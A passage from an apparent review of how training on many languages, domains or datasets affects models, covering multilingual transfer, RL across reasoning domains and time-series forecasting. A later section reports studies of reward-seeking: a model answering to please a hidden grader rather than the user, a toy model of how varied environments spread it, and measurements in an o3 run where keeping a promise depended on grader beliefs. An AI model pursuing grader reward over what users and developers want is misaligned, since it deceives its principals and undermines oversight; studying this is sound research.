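To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of the target and a second language. Both had 2 billion parameters. They noted the loss of the first model after 42 billion tokens and counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach it. The transfer score is

score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed)/(42 billion)

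Half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language. A score of zero means that it needed 42 billion target-language tokens, the same number as the monolingual model, out of 84 billion in total, so the second language neither helped nor hurt.

| Score | Total tokens (billions) | Tokens in the target language (billions) | Worth of one token of the second language, in target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
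| 1 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 84.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| −0.23 | 93.7 | 46.8 | −0.10 |
| −0.39 | 100.4 | 50.2 | −0.16 |

The last two rows are measured averages. Pairs of languages that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, scored −0.23 on average, and pairs with different scripts scored −0.39. Sharing a language family also raised the score, but by less. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the two languages can use the same tokens.

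The matrix covers 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but the team measured fewer than 100 combinations directly. They estimated the rest by fine-tuning a multilingual model on each language and measuring how its loss on the others changed. In cross-validation, these estimates explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores. They are accurate enough to show broad patterns, but not to help a developer choose reliably between two similar languages.

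English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. But how much one language helped another barely predicted how much the second helped the first, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, while transfer between Chinese and Farsi was very lopsided.

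In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry using a different measure, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a group's gains among its members. A language's contribution is the average reduction in loss from adding it to every possible set of the other languages. In one comparison, half of the training data was Chinese and nearly all the rest was either Spanish or Japanese. The loss on Chinese was much lower with Japanese than with Spanish, although the three languages belong to different families. Japanese and Chinese share many written characters, so this too suggests that script matters.

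Cao and colleagues found almost the same pattern of contributions in models with 50 and 243 million parameters. But Longpre and colleagues found that scores rose with model size, and that the scores of language pairs that interfered in small models were closer to zero in larger ones. Both findings can be true because Cao and colleagues measure each language's contribution relative to that of the most helpful language, so their numbers wouldn't change if every language became more helpful by the same amount.

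The most helpful language to add to a multilingual model's training data isn't always one closely related to the others. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on a group of mostly Slavic languages plus a large share of English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally until their share passed 50%. Above that, Russian helped slightly more when the other languages had little text of their own. Combining the two worked best. English web text covers more subjects, which may make up for its distance from the Slavic languages.

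### Why most pairs interfere when the formula shows transfer

The average scores are negative even though the formula's ψ indicates positive transfer, because ψ describes only the data term. The transfer score depends on the whole loss, including the effect of sharing capacity. Going from one language to two raises the capacity term by 8% and lowers the data term by 3%. At equal amounts of target text, the loss therefore rises unless the data term is nearly three times as large as the capacity term.

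The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs give a rough estimate of the result. For 2 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, the capacity term is 0.281 and the data term is 0.271. A second language would add 0.022 to the capacity term and subtract 0.007 from the data term. The bilingual model would need about 17% more target text to make up the difference, which corresponds to a score of −0.34. This score is between the two measured averages, though partly by luck, since the constants come from different data.

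The averages also weight every pair equally, including pairs with Urdu or Pashto, which interfered with all the other languages. The smaller mixtures on which the formula is based consist mostly of major languages, such as German, English, French and Spanish.

### Is the number of languages to blame?

Foroutan and colleagues argue that adding languages does little harm in itself. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. When they divided it in proportion to each language's natural share of web text, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 other languages. When they used temperature sampling, which gives languages with less text a larger share, the loss rose from 2.675 with 25 to 2.707 with 400.

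The other languages showed the same pattern. As the team added more languages, loss on the original ones stayed stable with natural shares but rose by up to about 0.1 with temperature sampling. The rise was smaller when the team kept the amount of text in the original languages constant. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the problem to limited capacity and the poor quality of much of the text in small languages. Changing the order of training didn't help. Models that started with English or a few major languages ended up with about the same loss on the remaining languages as models trained on everything at once.

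This result conflicts less with Longpre and colleagues' than it seems to, because K in their formula counts languages with equal shares of the training data. With natural shares, the 400th language has so little text that adding it hardly changes the mixture, and the model can use almost none of its capacity for it. The result is encouraging for developers who want to include small languages without making the model much worse in English, but it doesn't show that a model of this size can work well in 400 languages.

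The evidence on quality is also indirect. Temperature sampling gives more weight to noisy text, but it also reduces the amount of text in languages like German and French, which Foroutan and colleagues think help with English. Separating the two effects would require comparing clean and noisy text in the same languages and amounts.

Multilingual training can still hurt performance in models with over a billion parameters. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports that the same amount of English text produced a worse model in multilingual training than in English-only training. Sampling methods that favoured small languages helped those languages but substantially harmed the large ones, so the developers rejected these methods.

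### Adding capacity

If limited capacity causes the interference, adding capacity without changing the data should reduce it. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. A mixture-of-experts model contains several versions, called experts, of some of its layers, and theirs uses only one expert for each token. Adding experts lets the model store more while the computation per token stays about the same.

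The team trained some models on 12 languages and others on 200, then compared their loss on the 12 shared languages after both groups had trained on the same amount of text in each. The models used 93 to 590 million parameters per token.

| Number of experts | Average rise in loss on the 12 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With 32 experts, the performance drop from the extra languages was 83% smaller. Repeating the comparison with three random seeds at one model size gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%, so the effect is reliable but its exact size is uncertain. Benchmark results were less consistent. On a grammar test, experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12, but on two common-sense tests they helped less.

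In the largest of these models, the 200-language mixture gave a lower loss than the 12-language one early in training and a higher loss later. The formula of Longpre and colleagues predicts this reversal. When the model has trained on little text, the data term is large and other languages help to reduce it. As training continues, the data term shrinks but the capacity term doesn't, so the harm from sharing capacity among languages eventually outweighs the benefit of the extra data. With 32 experts, the reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute.

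Average loss can hide harm to individual languages. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and found that 1.92 times the compute restored the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of those languages still had higher loss than before. At 2.32 times the compute, all 50 had recovered.

Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, found the same drop in performance in models that read text as images. These models have no vocabulary, so dilution of the vocabulary can't be the cause. When the team went from 4 languages to 16 and kept the amount of text per language fixed, models with 86 million parameters scored lower on the original four languages on all five benchmarks. A model with 307 million parameters, trained on all 16, did better on those four languages than the small model trained on them alone. The team didn't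 train a large model on just four languages, so adding languages may still lower scores somewhat at the larger size.

For pixel models, adding four languages in the Latin script did about as much harm as adding four in new scripts. This fits the suggestion that a shared script normally helps through shared tokens, which these models don't have.

The pixel models were also tested on scripts missing from their training data. With the same total amount of text, a model trained on four languages classified sentences in these scripts better than an English-only model. Neither going from 4 languages to 16 nor using the larger model brought a consistent further gain on unseen scripts. Most of the benefit was for the added languages and others written in the same scripts.

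Language models represent words or texts as lists of numbers called embeddings. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) study how long these lists must be, in principle, to accommodate many languages. They require that every language has the same pattern of similarities between concepts, that a word is closer to its translations than to any word for another concept, and that no two words have the same embedding. They prove that, under these conditions, the length of the list need only grow with the logarithm of the number of languages.

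The proof builds each embedding from two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. Similarities within a language then depend only on the concept part, so their ranking is the same in every language. The language parts must differ enough to be told apart but be similar enough to keep translations close together. The number of language parts that can meet both conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly as many as there are in the world.

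This rules out one possible reason for the curse, but to predict the next word, a language model needs each language's vocabulary, spelling and grammar as well as an arrangement of concepts. The proof also assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it doesn't show that training will find such an arrangement. When Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight different set-ups, the embeddings got worse by every measure in four of them. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text.

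### Training from scratch or starting from a multilingual model

A developer who needs a model for only one language can train one from scratch or fine-tune a multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model they fine-tuned had already been trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. English made up 5% of those tokens, and no other language made up more than 1.4%.

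The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why. The comparison counts only the tokens used for the target language, not the trillion used to train the multilingual model, so it applies to developers who can get such a model for free. Longpre and Ebrahimi note that the crossover also depends on which multilingual model is used and what it was trained on. The crossover comes later for larger models. In their fit, the compute needed to reach it grows as N^1.65, where N is model size, so a model four times as large would need about 2.5 times as many tokens.

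Few languages have enough text to reach the crossover. Longpre and colleagues list MADLAD-400 totals for six languages, of which only English, Russian and French have more than 144 billion unique tokens. Chinese has 125 billion. Hindi has 7.9 billion, so a Hindi model would have to train on all its text 18 times to reach even 144 billion. A Swahili model would need 187 passes. For languages like these, a multilingual model is probably the better starting point even when compute is plentiful.

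## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on one domain or several

A developer who starts from a pretrained model still has to choose between training on one domain and training on several, but the model has already learned a lot about many domains from pretraining. Training on a few thousand examples can raise its accuracy by tens of percentage points, largely by making it use this earlier learning more reliably.

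*MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019), an early study of training on several datasets, covered ten reading-comprehension datasets, in which a model answers questions about a passage. Models trained on several of the datasets generalised robustly to others. Training on one dataset before fine-tuning on another also helped, even when the model started from BERT, a leading pretrained model at the time.

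More recent comparisons mostly use reinforcement learning (RL). In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict answers that someone else wrote. In RL it writes its own answers, and an automatic grader gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The three studies compared below all use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has the model write a group of answers to each problem and then calculates

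advantage = (reward − group average)/(standard deviation of the group)

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

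RL therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time. If each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers 99% of the time. If the chance is 1%, only 8% of groups contain both.

### Which domains benefit from the others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Base models have been pretrained but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The team took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: maths, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation, where the model works out what a program does without running it. They trained one model on each domain and one on all 18,000 problems.

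Reinforcement learning on other domains improved performance in maths, code and science. Performance on logic, simulation and table tasks improved little unless the model trained on them directly. In maths and code, training on other domains helped more with easier tests than with hard ones such as AIME, a mathematics competition.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and smaller model. They used 5,000 problems per domain. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained between the first and last training steps.

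| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths improved logic only slightly. Both teams suspect that the models saw so much maths in pretraining that RL on almost anything can bring out their maths ability, while logic puzzles were rarer and the models still have to learn to solve them. Neither team measured what was in the pretraining data.

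Cheng and colleagues have some indirect evidence from a larger run on their full collection of 92,000 problems. They measured how often at least one of *k* answers was correct. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the RL-trained one at 64 answers per problem, which suggests that RL mainly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver combines clues to fill in a grid, RL-trained models of both sizes solved problems that the original models did not solve even with many attempts.

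RL on one domain may raise a model's score in another simply by teaching it the answer format. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained both the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruct version, which has also been fine-tuned to follow instructions. RL on code alone raised the base model's score on Zebra puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, but raised the instruct model's score only from 31.5% to 32.1%. The base model probably learned very little about puzzles and mainly learned to give its answer in the required form, which the instruct model could already do.

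This problem affects any study that uses only base models. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit it by training until accuracy levelled off. They also found the same pattern of transfer in the 32-billion-parameter model, which was better at following instructions from the start. So the differences between domains are probably real, but the gains in maths may overstate how much reasoning carried over.

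### What mixing does to accuracy

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the mixed model did about as well on each domain as the specialist in that domain, and sometimes better. In this fixed-target comparison, the mixed model trained on the same 3,000 problems as each specialist, plus 15,000 from other domains, so the result shows that adding the other domains did little harm. The comparison doesn't test whether the added problems helped as much as 15,000 more from the target domain would have.

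The way Cheng and colleagues selected a version of each model may also have helped the mixture. They tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average score over 13 tasks from all the domains. For a specialist, that isn't necessarily the version that was best at its own domain.

Li and colleagues found a clearer drawback to mixing datasets within a single domain. They combined 5,400 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, with 2,400 grid puzzles. They tested the models on new knights-and-knaves puzzles and on Zebra.

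| Starting model | Training data | Knights and knaves | Zebra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Knights and knaves | 94.3% | 30.7% | 62.5% |
| Base | Grid puzzles | 16.6% | 34.6% | 25.6% |
| Base | Both | 89.3% | 34.7% | 62.0% |
| Instruct | Knights and knaves | 99.1% | 17.9% | 58.5% |
| Instruct | Grid puzzles | 14.0% | 36.2% | 25.1% |
| Instruct | Both | 83.3% | 36.6% | 60.0% |

Training on the combined data gave more balanced results but lowered the peak on knights and knaves by 5 points for the base model and 16 for the instruct model. On Zebra, it worked as well as training on grid puzzles alone.

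Li and colleagues also combined whole domains, starting from the base model. The table gives the average score in each domain. (The code score in the last row follows from the overall average that they report.)

| Training data | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Maths | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
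| Maths + code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% |
| Maths + puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |
| Code + puzzles | 32.1% | 74.9% | 55.2% |
| All three | 49.8% | 73.6% | 49.7% |

Training on all three domains barely lowered scores in maths and code, but it lowered the puzzle score by 12 points. Some of that drop may come from the training settings. Whenever the data included maths, Li and colleagues used the settings from their maths runs, which specify 12 passes through the data instead of the 25 in the puzzle runs. The mixed model may therefore have been trained on each puzzle only about half as often.

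The rows with two domains also show how mixing affects performance on the third. Training on maths and code gave a slightly better score on puzzles than training on either alone, and training on code and puzzles did the same for maths. But the model trained on maths and puzzles scored 44.9% on code, far below the models trained on either alone and the model before this training. Li and colleagues suggest this is because code differs too much from maths and puzzles in structure and language.

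Cheng and colleagues' larger run gives a rough idea of how mixed RL compares with RL on a narrower range of tasks. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% on 17 benchmarks, against 35.4% for the best competing model with openly available RL data. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 54.2% and 47.5%. Much of the lead came from tasks the competitors hadn't trained on, such as Zebra, where the smaller model scored 39.4% and none of its competitors got above 1%. But a maths-focused competitor beat the larger model on AIME, by 47.5% to 34.9%.

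Two of the 17 benchmarks were outside all six training domains. The smaller mixed model was slightly behind the best competitor on both. The larger one was level on one and ahead on the other, by 34.3% to 28.8%. The competing models differ in many ways, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of mixing, but they do show that training on six domains doesn't guarantee an advantage outside them.

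### Training in sequence

A developer can train a model on several domains mixed together or on one domain after another. Yang and colleagues compared mixing with every possible order of sequential training.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
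| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Maths did best with ordered training, while science and logic did best with mixing. When puzzles replaced logic, maths again did best with ordered training, and science and puzzles did best with mixing.

The usual worry about training on domains in sequence is that the model forgets what it learned first. Further training on maths did lower a science-trained model's science accuracy, from 38.3% to 25.4%. But maths accuracy was also lower when maths came second, at 77.8% after science compared with 82.8% for maths alone. In all 12 three-domain sequences, accuracy in both subjects was higher when maths came before science. Yang and colleagues don't know why and didn't separate the possible causes.

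The benefits of mixing or choosing the best order are less certain than the harm from a bad order. The best sequence beat the maths specialist by 1.2 points, or about 6 questions on a 500-question test. Mixing beat the logic specialist by 7 points, but in Yang and colleagues' training curves a logic-only model reached 97.7% on the logic test, higher than the mixed model's 95.4%. The two sets of results evidently aren't comparable, so the advantage of mixing could depend on how the models were tested. The 24-point loss in logic from the worst order is too large to dismiss this way.

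### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about puzzles. Li and colleagues' model scored 12 points lower on puzzles when other domains were added, but Yang and colleagues' mixed model did better on logic than their specialist, even though both studies used knights-and-knaves problems. The number of passes may explain part of this. The studies also used different companion data, with code included only by Li and colleagues, and different starting models, one Qwen3 and the other Qwen2.5. A model that saw more such puzzles in pretraining would need less practice on them and lose less when other problems take up part of its training.

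The amount of target data should also matter. Cheng and colleagues had 3,000 problems per domain, while Li and colleagues had 20,000 in maths and 12,000 in code. In Ben-David and colleagues' theory, outside data is most useful when target data is scarce, so a specialist limited to 3,000 problems is relatively easy to match. None of the three studies replaced target problems with problems from other domains while keeping the total fixed, which is the setup where mixing would be most likely to hurt.

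The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model mainly on hard maths, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher than after training on the full range of maths problems, but its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test, was 9.2 points lower. Two maths datasets can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether maths training helps with code.

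### Traits that spread along with skill

The grader checks the answer, but training changes everything that tends to accompany a correct answer. A model might become more verbose, for example, because its longer answers happened to be right more often. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. If *z* is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, and a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor *w*, apart from rescaling, then

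change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)/(average of w)

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain proportionally more probability than the others. Suppose that 10% of answers have some trait and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If a step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1, the average factor is 1.06 for answers with the trait and 1.04 for those without it. The trait's frequency rises from 10% to 10.17% after one step, and would reach 43% after 100 such steps if the success rates stayed the same.

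Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits of language models during GRPO training. The trait has to accompany the correct answers but need not cause them.

When a model is trained on several domains, whether a trait spreads depends on its average effect across all of them. For example, a habit might raise the success rate by 30 points in one environment but lower it by 5 points in each of nine others. (In RL, an environment is a set of tasks together with the way they are graded.) Training on the first environment alone strongly favours the habit. Training equally on all ten slightly suppresses it, because its average effect is −1.5 points. A strategy that adds 5 points in every environment does worse than the habit in the first environment but better in the mixture.

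### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

A model could do well in almost any domain by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user or developer wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, someone asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

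*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to ask when training would make such reasoning common. The expected reward in an environment is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · ℓ

where *p* is the probability that the model engages in reward-seeking, *s* is its average reward when it does, and ℓ is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls ℓ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others.

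All three quantities depend on adjustable numbers, which a sigmoid function converts to values between 0 and 1. If training simply moves these numbers in the direction that increases R, the number behind *p* changes at a rate proportional to

p · (1 − p) · (s − ℓ)

Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the local skill. When *p* is small, this change is very slow, because the model rarely uses reward-seeking and gets little feedback on it. Meanwhile, it trains on the local skill in nearly every answer. In a single environment, the local skill may come to earn as much reward as reward-seeking before reward-seeking is common, and reward-seeking then stops becoming more common.

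Having more environments changes the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them and local skills don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* starts at 1% and that reward-seeking at first earns 0.4 more than the local skill in every environment. Each local skill catches up after 50 steps of practice in its environment. Training lasts 400 steps, divided equally among the environments, and each step changes the parameter that determines *p* by exactly the expression above.

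| Environments | Steps in each | Total steps in which reward-seeking earns more | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 98% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. With eight environments, the model keeps getting tasks for which it has no local skill yet, so reward-seeking has an advantage throughout training. The jump in the last row is abrupt because reward-seeking spreads faster as it becomes more common.

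The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs. In this example, given enough steps, it takes between 5 and 6 environments to reach 50% from a starting point of 1%, and about 51 from 0.1%. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship from its own calculations, which assume that training continues until nothing changes. On logarithmic axes, the boundary is roughly a straight line. The number of environments thus acts as a threshold, somewhat like the number of tasks in the experiments with small transformers.

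The pattern also held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and learning carried over better between similar ones. This required reward-seeking to help on average and to transfer at least as well as the local skills. The post describes its model as unrealistic. Each answer counts as either reward-seeking or not, and the effects of transfer add up. The local skill also contributes nothing to reward-seeking answers. If it did, reward-seeking would spread even more easily.

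A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should favour any strategy that is useful in most environments, including the general reasoning skills that developers want. The toy model doesn't predict which general strategy will win. That depends on how common each one is at the start, how much it helps and how quickly the model being trained gets better at it.

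### Measuring the pressures in real training

To test such arguments, researchers have to measure these quantities in actual models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. Its basic quantity is the rate of a trait, which is how often the trait occurs in the model's behaviour. The framework quantifies which training pressures raise or lower that rate, so that researchers can compare rival explanations for a change.

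Van der Weij and colleagues confirmed the framework in tests on several models and RL set-ups. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The framework can describe changes in trait rates accurately without settling whether this is true, because the answer also depends on how well each strategy transfers between environments.

The best evidence that reward-seeking can grow during real training comes from Højmark and colleagues. Simply telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. So they fine-tuned the model on invented articles and textbook passages that presented the grader's preferences as fact. In one copy of the model, the documents implied that the grader prefers one style of code and that the developer prefers the opposite. In a second copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure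 is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the grader's preferred style − how often the second copy uses that same style

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. The two preferences need to conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader might adopt the style on the assumption that users like it too.

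Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while comparisons between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed fairly close to zero. The change also affected honesty in a test where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't complete its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than it did for the early version.

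They checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. The gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 for the original. A second model with weaker training of this kind changed much less, as expected.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased in that run, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary how diverse the training environments were, so the increase could be due to the amount of RL or to something about the particular tasks. It also may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. That was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the result for o3. Testing the toy model's prediction about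 variety would require training some copies of one model on a few environments and others on many, with equal compute, and comparing their grader gaps.

### When variety removes a bad habit

Variety in training can also prevent a model from learning the wrong thing. In a well-known case that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent in a video game got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right rather than look for the coin. If the coin had been in different places, running right would often have failed, and training would not have favoured it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of error across more than 100 training sequences and 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as a driver of agents' behaviour in those environments.

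Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in language models. RL on knights-and-knaves puzzles alone lowered the base model's average score on code from 67.5% to 56.1%. Adding the grid puzzles raised the score to 71.4%, higher than with either set alone. Similarly, training only on Countdown, a maths game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, cut the code score to 29.6%, but adding a broader set of maths problems raised it to 64.2%, again higher than with either set alone. They attribute the improvement with combined puzzles to the variety of the data, since a single set of puzzles has a fixed format that suits code badly.

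Combining the puzzle sets improved the instruct model's code score, but combining the maths sets did not, giving a score between those from training on each set separately. Training on maths and puzzles together led to a very low code score, which shows that adding variety can fail badly. The combined set was also larger in all these comparisons, so variety wasn't the only thing that changed.

Models can also come to depend on details unrelated to the domain. Li and colleagues trained the instruct model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, using one fixed template for the instructions around each problem. It then scored 73.2% on a maths test with that template and 1.8% with the standard Qwen template. The base model, trained in the same way, scored about the same with both. Mixing templates during training would be an easy way to discourage this dependence.

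## Time series forecasting and robot control

The language models in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments were all pretrained on a large part of the web, so none of them was strictly a specialist. Forecasting and robotics allow a more direct comparison between specialist and broadly trained models, because researchers in both fields often train a model on the target dataset alone. Anyone who proposes a broadly trained model has to show that it does better than these specialists. Broad training has worked more smoothly in forecasting than in robotics, probably because electricity readings and website traffic are easier to put into a common form than the movements of two different robots.

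### One forecaster for unrelated series

A household may use 0.4 kilowatts while a website gets 90,000 visits an hour. To train one model on both, developers normalise each stretch of data by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The series 80, 100, 120 and the series 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. The model forecasts in these units, and the program converts the result back to the original units. After normalisation, the datasets still have shapes in common, such as daily cycles, trends and spikes.

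Many forecasters also group consecutive readings into patches and treat each patch as a token. With patches of 32 readings, an input of 512 readings becomes 16 tokens.

A forecast is zero-shot if the model never trained on the target dataset, which makes it a case of cross-dataset transfer. The model still receives the recent history of the series as input, so it relies on in-context learning. A full-shot model trains on the target dataset's history, which is single-dataset training.

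Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the zero-shot approach in *Lag-Llama*. They collected 27 datasets from six domains, such as energy and transport, and kept some of the datasets out of training. Each of Lag-Llama's tokens holds values from fixed distances in the past rather than a patch. These values might be from a day or a week earlier, and the token also includes the date and time. The table compares the model with the best of 13 methods fitted to each dataset alone. The score measures the error of a probabilistic forecast, and lower is better.

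| Unseen dataset | Best specialist | Lag-Llama, zero-shot | Lag-Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.134 | 0.164 | 0.132 |
| Pedestrian counts | 0.223 | 0.285 | 0.227 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.017 |
| Cloud platform delays | 0.068 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Cloud requests | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| Beijing air pollution | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Exchange rates | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

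Without fine-tuning, Lag-Llama performed worse than the best specialist on all seven datasets. This comparison is a little unfair, because the best specialist varies by dataset and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. Zero-shot Lag-Llama had an average rank of 6.7 among the 15 methods, compared with 5.0 for the most consistent specialist. The fine-tuned version had the best average rank, 2.8.

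The specialist models have different architectures from Lag-Llama, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training data. Fine-tuning can also increase error when target data is scarce. Rasul and colleagues describe only one of the seven datasets, exchange rates, as coming from an entirely new domain. On that dataset, fine-tuning on a fifth of the history gave an error of 0.017, which was worse than without fine-tuning.

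### More data, or more kinds of data

Lag-Llama was trained on fewer than 8,000 series. For *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) assembled about 30 million series from 38 sources, with no source making up more than roughly 15% of the readings. They then trained a model with about 20 million parameters on smaller and smaller versions of this collection.

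The researchers shrank the collection by taking the same fraction of every source, cutting long series and randomly dropping short ones. The loss then followed a power law across four orders of magnitude in dataset size. When they shrank the collection in ways that did not preserve its diversity, they saw no clear scaling.

This makes sense because removing sources reduces both the amount of data and its diversity. A collection that has lost 19 of its 38 sources may have half as many readings, but it also has no examples of half the kinds of series in the test. Similarly, in the experiments with invented tasks, adding more sequences from the same functions had a very different effect from adding more functions. Edwards and colleagues held diversity fixed, so they didn't test whether a more diverse collection gives better forecasts. Their result is a warning about how to measure the benefit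 of more data.

### A law for input length and model size

By 2026 there were enough pretrained forecasters to compare them systematically. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 21 of them on 23 tasks from six domains. The models had between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters and came from several families, including Chronos, Moirai, TimesFM and Toto 2.0. The team divided each model's error by that of a simple baseline that repeats the value from the previous season, such as the same hour yesterday. A relative error below 1 therefore beats the baseline. Their formula for the relative error R, averaged over tasks, is

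ln R = 0.966 + 0.0429 ln H − 0.362 ln L − 0.00185 ln N · ln L + 0.0222 (ln L)²

where H is the number of steps to forecast, L the number of past readings in the input and N the number of parameters in millions. For forecasts of 96 steps, the formula gives these relative errors:

| Readings in the input | 10 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| 512 | 0.771 | 0.732 |
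| 4,096 | 0.705 | 0.657 |

A longer history helps far more than a larger model. The small model with 4,096 readings outperforms a model a hundred times larger with 512. Because of the product of ln N and ln L, model size matters more when the history is longer. Because of the squared term, extra history stops helping at about 3,800 readings for the small model and 4,600 for the large one.

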